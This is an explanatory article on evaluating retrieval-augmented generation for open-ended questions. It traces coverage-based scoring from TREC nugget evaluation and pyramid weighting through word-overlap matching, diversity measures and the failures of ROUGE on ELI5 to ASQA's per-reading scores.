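# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation on open-ended questions: why strict correctness fails and what coverage-based metrics offer

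## Retrieval-augmented answers, open-ended questions and how answers are scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component retrieves passages for a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date and will not include a company's private files. Search engines that reply with a written, linked answer use RAG, as do many assistants that organisations run over their own documents.

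Answers are easy to check when a question has one right answer, but many questions do not. An answer to such a question can be accurate in every sentence and still omit something the reader needed. Coverage scores are meant to measure that omission. An evaluator lists the facets of the question, meaning the aspects that a complete answer would address, and calculates the share of them that the answer addresses.

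### From question to cited answer

Work starts before any question arrives. Software splits the document collection into passages of a workable size, usually called chunks, and builds an index of them. When a query comes in, a retriever compares it with the index and returns the best matches. It may match on shared words, on numerical representations of meaning, or on both. Some systems rewrite the query first, or reorder the passages afterwards. The system then puts the surviving passages into the model's prompt next to the query, and the model writes. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, reduce this to two functions, a retriever R and a generator G:

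chunks = R(q, D, k)

m = G(chunks, q)

Here q is the query, D the document collection, k the number of passages the retriever returns and m the finished answer.

The simplest systems run these steps once, in a fixed order. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer "agentic" systems, in which the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. These systems use the same stages, but the sequence is not set in advance.

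Many systems also attach citations. TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included a RAG track in 2025 with 105 queries. Answers could be up to 400 words long, and each sentence had to cite the passages that supported it. Assessors then checked citation support, meaning whether the cited passage backs the sentence (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported, even if it is true. In the organisers' sample answer, on the social impact of sport, two sentences about racial and gender disparities have no citation, so they would count as unsupported.

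### Never found, or found and not used

An answer can lack a fact it should include because the retriever never returned a passage containing it, or because the model left it out despite having the passage. The reader sees the same gap in both cases, which Tang and colleagues raise as an objection to scoring only final answers. The distinction matters in practice because the two failures need different fixes, and better search won't help a model that already had the passage.

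Evidence may be "never found" either because the retriever cannot reach the passage or because the system never searches for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates these causes by keeping the retriever, documents and model fixed and adding only a register of which parts of the question were still open and which passages supported the settled ones. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts in sequence, failures from missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 with one retriever and from 383 to 274 with another. The retrievers could therefore already reach a good part of the "missing" evidence. However, with the register, the system more often marked a part as settled too early or declined to answer.

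Evidence can also be lost between retrieval and generation. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separately counts "packing failures", in which the evidence that contains the answer does not reach the final prompt. In the same experiments, retrieving more passages made it more likely that the right one was among them, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined. One explanation is that a longer, noisier prompt makes the right evidence harder to pick out.

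*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) found that the model overrode the retrieved evidence with its trained-in knowledge in 28.4% of facets on medical questions, while failures of the evidence itself accounted for 7.0%. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, the figures were 42.3% and 5.8%. The paper treats this as a fundamental limit of the architecture. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two datasets, on which the ratios were about four to one and seven to one. With a thinner document collection, search would presumably cause a larger share of the failures.

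A natural way to diagnose a RAG system on open-ended questions is to check each facet against both the retrieved passages and the answer. Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024) do this in *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* and sort facets into four cases. A facet can appear in both places, in neither, in the passages only, or in the answer only. If it appears only in the passages, this suggests that the generator failed to use it. If it appears only in the answer, it probably came from the model's training.

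### Factoid and open-ended questions

*Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025), a survey of 63 papers, illustrates a typical test item with the question "What is the capital of Switzerland?". The dataset stores the question, a passage with the relevant fact and a reference answer, "Bern". A reference answer is one that somebody wrote or chose in advance for scoring other answers. Strict correctness means judging an answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. For "Bern", a program can do this by matching strings.

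This is a factoid question. *MinosEval* (2025) defines factoid questions as those whose answers should contain explicit information, such as entities or facts, whereas answers to non-factoid questions are much less constrained. According to the annotation guidelines of *WildSEEK* (2026), "Who is" and "When did" tend to signal a factoid query, while "Why", "Should I" and "Compare" tend to signal an analytical one, which needs reasoning or synthesis. Answer length is a poorer guide because, as *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) points out, one question can have correct answers of quite different lengths. For example, the question about Bern would be no more open if someone answered it with a whole paragraph.

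An open-ended question is a non-factoid question that different answers can satisfy, usually by addressing several facets. Two good answers may share almost no sentences, so a mismatch with the reference answer is weak evidence of poor quality. Xie and colleagues therefore describe strict correctness as difficult to define for such long answers.

A list of facets gives the evaluator something else to check against. The sports query at TREC 2025 mentioned athlete pay, inclusion, culture and business, and then equipment, training and mindset. Upadhyay and colleagues report a breakdown into nine smaller topics, which language models drafted and human annotators reviewed. An answer need not match any particular text to do well against such a list. It has to say something adequate about each item. Other researchers write their facets as smaller questions, as short facts ("nuggets") or as items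 in a marking rubric, but the calculation is much the same:

coverage = facets the answer addresses / facets on the list

### What share is good, and what share is there

Most scores for long answers start by cutting the text into claims, single statements that someone can check. "Freezing halts spoilage and costs little" contains two. Ru and colleagues extract claims from the system's answer and from a reference answer, and compute two proportions:

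precision = correct claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

recall = reference claims that the answer contains / all claims in the reference

Suppose an answer makes four claims, all correct, and conveys four of the ten claims in the reference. Its precision is 4/4, or 1, and its recall is 4/10, or 0.4. A reader who saw only the precision would not know that the answer omits six of the reference's claims.

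Precision divides by the number of claims in the answer, so it does not penalize a system for omitting a difficult matter. Faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, has the same denominator and also fails to detect omissions. It measures support rather than truth, so a claim can be faithful to a passage that is wrong. Recall and coverage divide by the number of items on a list that comes from outside the answer. They therefore detect omissions, but the score depends on who drew up the list. If the list gains three facets that the answer does not address, coverage falls even though the answer is unchanged.

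Scoring requires deciding whether a passage supports a claim, or whether two sentences on vitamins count as addressing a facet. Human assessors are slow and expensive, so much recent work uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human. This can become circular when the same model, or a closely related one, both writes and scores the text, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *DoGMaTiQ* that scores may then be too high.

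### How researchers test a metric

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgments, such as which of two answers people prefer. Ru and colleagues compared eight RAG systems in all 28 possible pairs, sampling one question per pair in each of ten subject areas, for a total of 280 pairs of answers. Two annotators compared the answers in each pair on correctness, completeness and overall quality, using five grades from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". A good metric should give the higher score to the answer that people prefer. The simplest measure of this is the share of pairs on which it does so, which would be 50% for random guessing.

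The other common way is correlation. Researchers score a set of systems with the metric and with human judges, then measure how closely the two sets of numbers move together, from -1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement. For rankings they generally use Kendall's tau, which works by counting pairs. Take every possible pair of systems. Let P be the number of pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

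tau = (P - Q) / (P + Q)

Four systems make six pairs. If the metric puts one pair in the wrong order, tau is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. The share of swapped pairs is (1 - tau)/2, so a tau of 0.84 means that 8% of pairs are swapped. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses a version of tau that corrects for ties.

High agreement values can mislead because researchers usually average each system's scores over all questions and rank the averages, and averaging cancels much of the error on single answers. (At TREC, one system's answers to all the questions form a "run", so this is called "run-level" agreement.) *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives an example from machine translation, where the word-overlap score BLEU correlated with human judgment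 above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments of text. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, reports the same contrast across several studies.

Automatic coverage-style scores of RAG answers also agree with human-based scores more closely on the ranking of systems than on individual answers. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) compared a fully automatic score with one that relied on human assessors. Tau between the two rankings of runs was 0.887. It dropped to 0.490 when they computed it for each question and averaged the results, and to 0.328 when they pooled every combination of question and run. They call their own method "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". A developer could reasonably use such a score to choose between two systems, but using it to decide whether a particular answer left something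 out is much riskier.

Easy comparisons also inflate the figures. If a test includes some very weak systems, any sensible metric will rank them last, which raises its agreement with human rankings. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined a tau of 0.89 between human and automatic rankings of 75 retrieval systems. Among the best 20 systems, tau was 0.51, so the rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues found even weaker agreement for ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Papers typically reported improvements of about 0.5 points, and for systems that close together, ROUGE had almost no correlation with human rankings.

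Human rankings of systems are noisy too. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly redrew the documents on which people had judged each system, about 100 at a time, and the resulting rankings agreed with each other at a tau of only 0.8 to 0.85. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) compares automatic metrics with human evaluations of 2,079 long answers and finds that an answer's length and style, and the category of question, can bias the metrics.

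### An invented example: fresh or frozen vegetables

The different scores are easier to compare on a single example. The question "Are fresh or frozen vegetables healthier?" comes from Xie and colleagues, but the facet list and the three answers below are invented. A useful answer depends on how people store, cook and season the vegetables, even though the question seems to need only a one-word reply. The six facets fall into three types that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024: core facets are central to the question, background facets help a reader understand it, and follow-up facets are what a reader might ask next.

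| Facet | Type |
| --- | --- |
| Nutrients lost in freezing | Core |
| Nutrients lost while fresh produce is in storage | Core |
| Effect of cooking | Core |
| Added salt or sauces | Core |
| How freezing is done | Background |
| Cost and taste | Follow-up |

Answer A is short and makes five claims, all about the nutrients vegetables lose in freezing. The retrieved passages support all five.

Answer B is broader and makes eight claims. Six of them cover three core facets: losses during freezing, losses during storage and the effect of cooking. The other two explain how freezing is done. The passages support seven of the eight.

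Answer C repeats B word for word and adds two claims on cost and taste that the passages support. None of the three answers mentions salt or sauces.

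## 2003 to 2012: scoring answers by lists of expected facts

Assessors were scoring answers against lists of expected facts by 2003, long before language models wrote the answers. Until then, the question-answering track at TREC had focused on factoid questions such as "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?". In 2003 it combined 413 factoid and 37 list questions with 50 definition questions, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?". According to a presentation by Donna Harman, the definition questions made up a quarter of the final score.

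The name "definition questions" is slightly misleading. In *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) suggest reading these questions as "Tell me interesting things about X", which makes them open-ended. Systems at the time usually answered by copying fragments from newspaper articles, and TREC did not limit the number or length of these fragments.

### The nugget method

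*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), by Ellen Voorhees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a pilot test of a way to score such answers, with 25 questions and eight runs. Two assessors first gave each answer marks out of ten for content and for organisation. They agreed on the two best systems and the two worst but ranked the middle ones differently, largely because they did not interpret "organisation" the same way.

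For each question, an assessor then read all the systems' answers, together with a definition by the question's author, and wrote a list of nuggets. A nugget was a fact that the assessor could judge, yes or no, to be present in an answer. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to include it. TREC later called the rest "okay". Finally, the assessor marked which nuggets each answer contained, going by meaning rather than wording and counting repeats once.

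For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor listed six nuggets. Three were vital: Reeve's work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. One system's answer contained the first two, plus an "okay" nugget about his campaigning on spinal cord injury, so its recall was 2/3.

Recall alone would not work as a score, because a system could get full marks by returning the entire document collection. Precision would penalize the extra material, but calculating it requires the total number of facts in the answer. Assessors found these too hard to count, for example in a fragment about starring in ABC's remake of *Rear Window*. Voorhees therefore based precision on length. Each matched nugget, vital or okay, adds 100 characters to the answer's allowed length, not counting spaces, and precision falls once the answer exceeds its total allowance.

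Let r be the number of vital nuggets in the answer, a the number of okay nuggets in it, V the number of vital nuggets on the list, and l the answer's length in characters. Then

recall = r / V

allowance = 100 × (r + a)

precision = 1 if l is within the allowance, otherwise 1 - (l - allowance) / l

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The last line is the F measure, a weighted average of precision and recall that is zero if either is zero. The parameter β sets how much more recall matters than precision. Voorhees set β to 5 and called the value arbitrary. TREC lowered it to 3 in 2004 after deciding that 5 favoured recall too heavily.

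Suppose a list has four vital nuggets, and a 500-character answer contains three of them and one okay nugget. Recall is 3/4. The allowance is 400 characters, so precision is 1 - 100/500, or 0.8. If the answer doubles in length without gaining a nugget, precision halves:

| | 500 characters | 1,000 characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| F with β = 5 | 0.752 | 0.726 |
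| F with β = 3 | 0.755 | 0.690 |
| F with β = 1 | 0.774 | 0.522 |

With the 2003 setting, adding 500 characters of padding lowers F by less than 0.03. If the extra text included the fourth vital nugget, F would rise to 0.963. A system that was unsure what mattered was therefore better off writing more. The okay nugget has little effect on the score, since the 500-character answer would still score 0.743 without it.

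The choice of β also affected which system won. In the pilot, system F averaged 936 characters per answer and came first with β at 5. System G averaged 165 characters and took first place when Voorhees gave precision more weight.

The pilot's rankings were otherwise stable. Two assessors working from their own lists ranked the systems in the same order, except for two runs with almost identical scores. However, Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports that in the full-scale evaluation, which had 50 questions, two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was better, and relatively few did. Teams had also submitted 13 pairs of runs with identical answers to the open-ended questions, which accidentally tested the assessors' consistency. In two of these pairs, assessors scored ten or more of the 64 questions differently, although the average scores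 within a pair never differed by more than 0.012.

### Who decides what is vital

Only vital nuggets count towards recall, so an answer's score depends heavily on one person's opinion of which facts are vital, especially when the list has few of them. For one TREC 2005 question about the F16 fighter, the only vital nugget was "First F16s built in 1974". An answer without that fact scored zero, whatever else it contained.

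Such zeros were common. In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) found that the median run scored zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. On most questions in 2004 and 2005, at least half of the runs therefore scored zero, and the score could not distinguish a mediocre answer from a useless one.

The ranking of systems seems to depend mostly on how many listed facts each system finds, with the labels deciding the order only when systems are close. In their 2005 paper, Lin and Demner-Fushman kept the human matching of nuggets to answers fixed and changed only the labels. When they made every nugget vital, Kendall's tau with the official ranking was about 0.92. When they assigned the labels at random, it was still between 0.81 and 0.84. First place in 2004 was close enough to depend on the labels. Over 1,000 random relabellings,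 one run came first 511 times and another 463 times.

Real assessors also disagree, though less than random labels do. For the 2006 paper, nine people relabelled every nugget from the three years. Rankings based on their individual labels agreed with the official ones at an average tau of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year, so roughly one pair of runs in twenty changed order.

Even the same assessor may label a fact differently the second time. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) describes how, at TREC 2006, NIST had the assessor who wrote each list of facts label it again. In the paper's example, a list of six facts about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward, the assessor first marked the couple's long courtship as vital and later did not. Only one of the six facts, the chapel where the wedding took place, was marked vital in a majority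 of nine sets of labels.

Lin and Demner-Fushman attributed this to legitimate differences about what matters, rather than to error. They proposed counting votes to deal with it, an idea they took from the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau had proposed in 2004 for scoring summaries. In that method, several people summarise the same material, and annotators mark the units of content in their summaries. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. The units form a pyramid when sorted by weight, with a few that everybody included at the top and many that only one person included at the bottom. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible with that number of units.

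Nugget pyramids are a cheaper version. The original assessor's list stays as it is, and other assessors only vote on whether each nugget is vital. A nugget's weight is its number of votes divided by the highest number that any nugget on the same list received. Recall becomes

weighted recall = total weight of the nuggets in the answer / total weight of all nuggets on the list

For example, the list for AARP, the American organisation for older people, has four officially vital nuggets, which got weights of 1.0 (largest seniors' organisation), 0.9 (membership from age 50), 0.8 (over 30 million members) and 0.7 (largest dues-paying organisation). Its five okay nuggets together got 0.5, for a total of 3.9. Under the old rule, an answer with any three of the vital nuggets and no others has a recall of 0.75. Under the new rule, its recall is 0.69 if it lacks the nugget about dues and 0.62 if it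 lacks the one about being the largest seniors' organisation. An answer with only the okay nuggets about volunteers and research spending has a weighted recall of 0.08 instead of zero.

With ten sets of votes, rankings from the pyramid agreed with those from individual assessors at an average tau of 0.93 to 0.94. Part of that improvement comes from including each assessor's own votes in the pyramid. More convincingly, the number of questions with a median score of zero fell from 22 to 17 for 2003, from 41 to 23 for 2004 and from 44 to 27 for 2005. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in agreement, while the number of zero medians kept falling until there were about five assessors.

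NIST tried pyramid scoring alongside its official score in 2006, which took each assessor a couple of hours. Dang and Lin found that the two scores correlated at 0.987 for whole runs but only 0.870 for single questions. Pyramid scoring distinguished runs usefully but not dramatically better, with statistically significant differences in 617 of the 1,711 possible pairs, compared with 557 under the official score.

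One objection is that the weights describe an average user who may not exist. To preserve the differences between users, Dang and Lin computed the ordinary F separately from each assessor's labels and averaged the results, and got almost the same scores. A more serious problem is that assessors can only vote on facts that are on the list. If the first assessor overlooked a fact, it has no weight, even if all the others would have called it vital.

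### Matching by word overlap

Even with pyramids, assessors still had to read every answer to see which nuggets it contained, which was the slowest step. A team that had changed its system essentially had to wait for the next large evaluation to find out whether the change helped. In 2005 Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed POURPRE, an automatic substitute for the manual reading.

The program compares each nugget with each fragment of an answer and counts how many of the nugget's words appear there. The nugget's score is the best count divided by the number of words in the nugget. If one fragment contains three of a nugget's four words and another contains only the fourth, the score is 3/4, because matches from different fragments are not combined. These fractions replace the assessor's yes-or-no decisions in the formula for F. A nugget earns the full 100-character allowance if even one of its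 words appears in the answer.

This worked surprisingly well for ranking systems. The main variant's rankings correlated with the official ones at a tau of 0.878 for 2003 and 0.833 for 2004. ROUGE, applied to all the nuggets joined into one reference text, reached at most 0.843 and 0.786. For 2003, POURPRE put 81 of 1,431 pairs of runs in the wrong order, and the official scores within each of those pairs differed by at most 0.061. Lin and Demner-Fushman doubted that closer agreement would mean much, since differences below 0.1 were within the noise and a better fit might only reproduce one assessor's arbitrary judgments.

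The method is much cruder on individual nuggets. One nugget about the Cassini space probe read "32 kilograms plutonium powered". The assessor accepted a system's sentence about a "32 kilogram plutonium fuel payload to power" the journey, but only two of the nugget's four words match exactly, so it would score 0.5. Reducing words to their stems fixes this case, but over whole evaluations stemming raised agreement slightly for 2003 and lowered it slightly for 2004. Stemming doesn't help with a paraphrase that uses entirely different words, and a sentence that denied the nugget using the nugget's own words would get full marks.

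This weakness was probably much harder to see because the systems copied text from their sources. Assessors wrote their nuggets after reading the copied fragments, so the nuggets and the answers often shared vocabulary. Matching words would be harder if a language model rephrased its sources. POURPRE also still needed a person to write the list of nuggets. TREC returned to both problems in 2024, when Pradeep and colleagues used language models to write and match the nuggets in a framework called AutoNuggetizer.

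### Subtopics in search results

Search researchers had a similar problem with ranked lists. The usual measures judged each document separately, so ten documents repeating one relevant fact could score as well as ten that each added something. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, used 20 TREC topics for which assessors had listed subtopics and recorded which documents covered them. A query on uses of robotics had 35, among them spot welding, pipe laying and a talking robot. Their measure is coverage applied to the first K documents:

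subtopic recall at K = different subtopics covered by the first K documents / all subtopics of the query

A low value may result from the collection rather than the system, because some topics have no documents that cover several subtopics at once. Zhai and colleagues therefore also compare the system's ordering with the best possible one. If the best ordering needs four documents to cover half of the subtopics and the system's ordering needs ten, the system's "subtopic precision" at that level of recall is 4/10.

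Subtopic recall gives no credit for a second document on the same subtopic. That is harsh if the first document was poor or the assessor misjudged it. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, reduce the credit gradually instead. They describe both the user's need and the documents as sets of nuggets, and let α be the probability that a document really contains a nugget when an assessor has marked it as present. If r earlier documents carry that mark, the chance that the user still lacks the nugget is (1 - α)^r. This discount is the basis of their measure, alpha-nDCG:

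gain(k) = sum over nuggets i of J(k, i) × (1 - α)^r(i, k-1)

DCG(K) = sum for k from 1 to K of gain(k) / log₂(1 + k)

alpha-nDCG(K) = DCG(K) / DCG(K) of the best possible ordering

J(k, i) is 1 if the document at rank k contains nugget i and 0 if not, and r(i, k-1) is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain it. The logarithm reduces the credit for documents further down the list, which fewer users reach. With α at 0.5, a nugget is worth 1 the first time it appears, 0.5 the second and 0.25 the third.

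Clarke and colleagues illustrate the idea with a search for Norwegian Cruise Lines, using six TREC questions about the company as nuggets. Of the ten documents retrieved, a and e answer two questions each, four in total. Documents b and g answer one each, so counting the questions each document answers gives b and g the same score. But b answers one of the four already covered, while g is the only document to answer a fifth. No document answers the sixth. Subtopic recall after three documents is therefore 4/6 for the order a, e, b and 5/6 for a, e, g. If those ten documents were the whole collection and α were 0.5, alpha-nDCG after three documents would be 0.93 for the first order and 1 for the second.

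The ranking a, e, g gets a perfect score because the measure divides by the score of the best ordering available, so the sixth question, which no document answers, doesn't lower the score. Subtopic recall divides by the full list of questions, so the unanswered one does lower it. Dividing by the best ordering is fairer to someone tuning a search engine, while subtopic recall is more informative for a reader who wanted the sixth question answered. Neither measure evaluates what a system writes from the documents.

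## 2019 to 2023: why matching a reference answer fails

By 2019, language models could write paragraph-long answers, and researchers wanted a quick way to score them. Most compared each answer with a reference answer, using metrics from factoid question answering and summarisation. As late as 2025, *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* reported that most evaluations of long answers still relied on matching strings or short runs of words.

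### Four ways to compare an answer with a reference

*SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, uses exact match and token F1 (a token is roughly a word). Other evaluations use containment, which only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer, or ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that accounts for word order.

exact match = 1 if the answer and the reference are identical, otherwise 0

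containment = 1 if the answer includes the reference word for word, otherwise 0

token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the longest shared sequence / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The shared words must appear in the same order in both texts, but other words may come between them. If a question has several references, the evaluator usually keeps the best score.

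In one example from *SQuAD*, two people answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The table uses the longer phrase as the reference and adds three invented answers. All scores exclude the word "the".

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| monsoon trough | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| monsoon trough movement | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
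| It is the movement of the monsoon trough | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It is not the movement of the monsoon trough | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The second answer shares three words with the reference, so its token F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86. Only "monsoon trough" is in the same order as in the reference, so the answer's ROUGE-L is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 0.57. The last answer contradicts the reference, yet it passes the containment check and has a higher token F1 than the first.

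These scores are imperfect even for short answers. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and token F1 was 86.8%, and most of the mismatches came from inessential phrases like the one above. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives an example where the reference is "8 September 2010" and the answer is "September 8, 2010". *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) checked models' answers to factoid questions by hand and found that exact match had severely underestimated the models' accuracy, mostly because correct answers took a different form from the reference.

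All of these are problems of wording, and a better comparison could in principle fix them. Long answers brought a different problem.

### ELI5 and its top-voted references

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) contains about 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. Answers average 130 words, and the reference for each question is the answer with the most votes.

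On 63% of the questions, at least one other answer also had enough votes to count as valid. Fan and colleagues knew that this diversity was a problem for ROUGE, but still used the score because they found it useful for ranking related models. They also tried giving a model the first 80% of the reference and scoring only its completion. This leaves less room for legitimate variation, and the results correlated with human judgments of quality. However, it tests whether a model can finish someone else's answer, which is not what a user needs.

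ROUGE already misranked systems in this first experiment. Two versions of a language model had ROUGE-L scores of 20.5 and 23.1 out of 100, while a system that copied sentences from web pages scored 17.5. But human raters judged the language model worse than any other system in at least 91% of comparisons. Its answer about jellyfish includes "The nerve is like the muscle, it is just a muscle". Fan and colleagues concluded that ROUGE could not be used to compare systems that write text with systems that copy it.

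The references were good answers by the standards of the time. Raters preferred them to each trained model's output in at least 85.5% of comparisons.

### Copying the question five times

Two years later, in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a retrieval-based system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, then investigated what its score meant. They compared the system with two baselines that don't try to answer the question. One repeats the question five times, because longer outputs tend to score higher on ROUGE-L. The other returns the answer to a random question from the training data. The table also includes RAG, the 2020 system that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name, and BART + DPR, another early retrieval-based system.

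| Output | ROUGE-L on the validation questions |
| --- | --- |
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| System by Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |
| Best-matching pair of human answers | 26.2 |

Repeating the question as the answer outscored both earlier systems here. On the hidden test questions it scored 16.9, still above RAG at 14.1 but just below BART + DPR at 17.4. The new system also outscored the longest human answer, yet volunteers who compared the two directly preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties.

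The human scores may be a little low because people answering on Reddit can read the earlier replies and may deliberately add something different. That would reduce the overlap between human answers, but it doesn't explain why repeating the question scores so well. Krishna and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of the answers and the very large number of possible ones. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many plausible answers, so a good one may overlap with the reference little more than a bad one that reuses the question's words.

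They also tested whether their system used the text it retrieved. When they replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges noticed little difference either. In one setting, 40% of ratings favoured the answer from real retrieval and 33% the answer from random paragraphs. In another, with more varied output, 31% favoured real retrieval and 37% the random paragraphs.

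One likely cause is overlap between the training and validation questions. Crowdworkers checked 300 validation questions and found a paraphrase in the training data for 81% of them, so the system could draw on what it had learned in training. This result concerns a small model trained on one forum's questions and does not show that current RAG systems ignore their passages. The weakness in the scoring is more general. The leaderboard's combined score for retrieval and writing only checked whether the right page came first and whether the answer resembled a reference, so a system could do well on both without using the page. Rerunning a system with random passages is still an easy way to test whether it uses what it retrieves.

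### What experts look for

Volunteers had trouble judging the ELI5 answers too, since many of the topics were technical and unfamiliar to them. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, therefore hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better answer in each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining why. The pairs matched a highly upvoted human answer with either a GPT-3 answer written without retrieval or a human answer with fewer votes. Two or three experts judged some of the pairs, which brought the total to 260 judgments, and each question took 15 to 30 minutes.

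The experts preferred GPT-3's answer about 62% of the time. The rate ranged from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer. By then, similarity to a popular Reddit answer was a doubtful goal, because a model that wrote a better answer would lose points for differing from the reference. ELI5 had also used votes to pick its references, and votes were a rough guide to quality. When experts compared two human answers, they chose the one with more votes only 62% of the time.

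Xu and colleagues then analysed 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Both groups cared equally about how easy an answer was to follow, but crowdworkers put more weight on conciseness and specific detail. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of these differences. Still, it is plausible that people without expertise often can't tell what an answer has left out.

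One pair of answers, on why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides, shows what completeness meant. GPT-3 gave a hormonal cause and an environmental one, while the human answer gave a single theory involving scalp tension. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered more causes, but added that both answers had missed a third, genetics.

Xu and colleagues checked how often automatic scores picked the answer that people had preferred. They used their own expert data and judgments from the WebGPT project and Krishna and colleagues' study. BERTScore and BLEURT use language models to compare an answer with a reference, so they can recognise some paraphrases.

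| Method of choosing | Expert pairs | WebGPT, two model answers | ELI5, human against model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 43% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 51% | 46% |
| BLEURT | 62% | 54% | 42% |
| The longer answer | 68% | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-3 trained on human preferences | 69% | 59% | 60% |
| Another person | 80% | 73% | not measured |

On the 109 expert pairs that had a reference, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so ROUGE's 58% is hardly evidence that it works. Choosing the longer answer beat all three reference-based scores in every column, but it scored only 52% on pairs comparing WebGPT's answers with human ones.

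The last row suggests that the task is difficult partly because experts don't always prefer the same answer. They agreed on about four pairs in five. Xu and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as error, because one expert may value completeness where another values clarity. They recommend scoring such properties separately instead of using a single overall score.

### ASQA scores each reading of a question

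In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) had already tried scoring completeness separately for ambiguous factoid questions, where it is easier to score. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two readings, each with its own short answer, because a revolution that year replaced one ruler with another. A good long answer gives both and explains how they are related.

ASQA contains 6,316 such questions. Each has between two and six readings, which annotators on an earlier project had listed with their short answers. The simplest score applies containment to each reading:

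STR-EM = readings whose short answer appears in the long answer / readings on the list

An answer that names only one of the two rulers scores 1/2. The TREC assessors of 2003 would have recognized this as a measure of coverage, with each reading of the question treated as a facet.

Like other containment metrics, STR-EM can give credit for false statements, because it checks only whether the reference answers appear in the response. Asked who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, one model wrote that Rick Kriseman won in 2016 and Rick Baker in 2017. There was no election in 2016, and Kriseman won in 2017. The reference list has three readings of the question, for 2009, 2013 and 2017, and Kriseman is the right answer to two of them. STR-EM would be 2/3 because his name appears in the response.

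Stelmakh and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. A separate reading-comprehension model receives the long answer and each fully specified question, such as who won in 2017, and extracts a short answer. The score, Disambig-F1, is the average token F1 between these extracted answers and the listed ones. It measures recall only, so they combined it with ROUGE-L, which drops when an answer contains a lot of unnecessary text:

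DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

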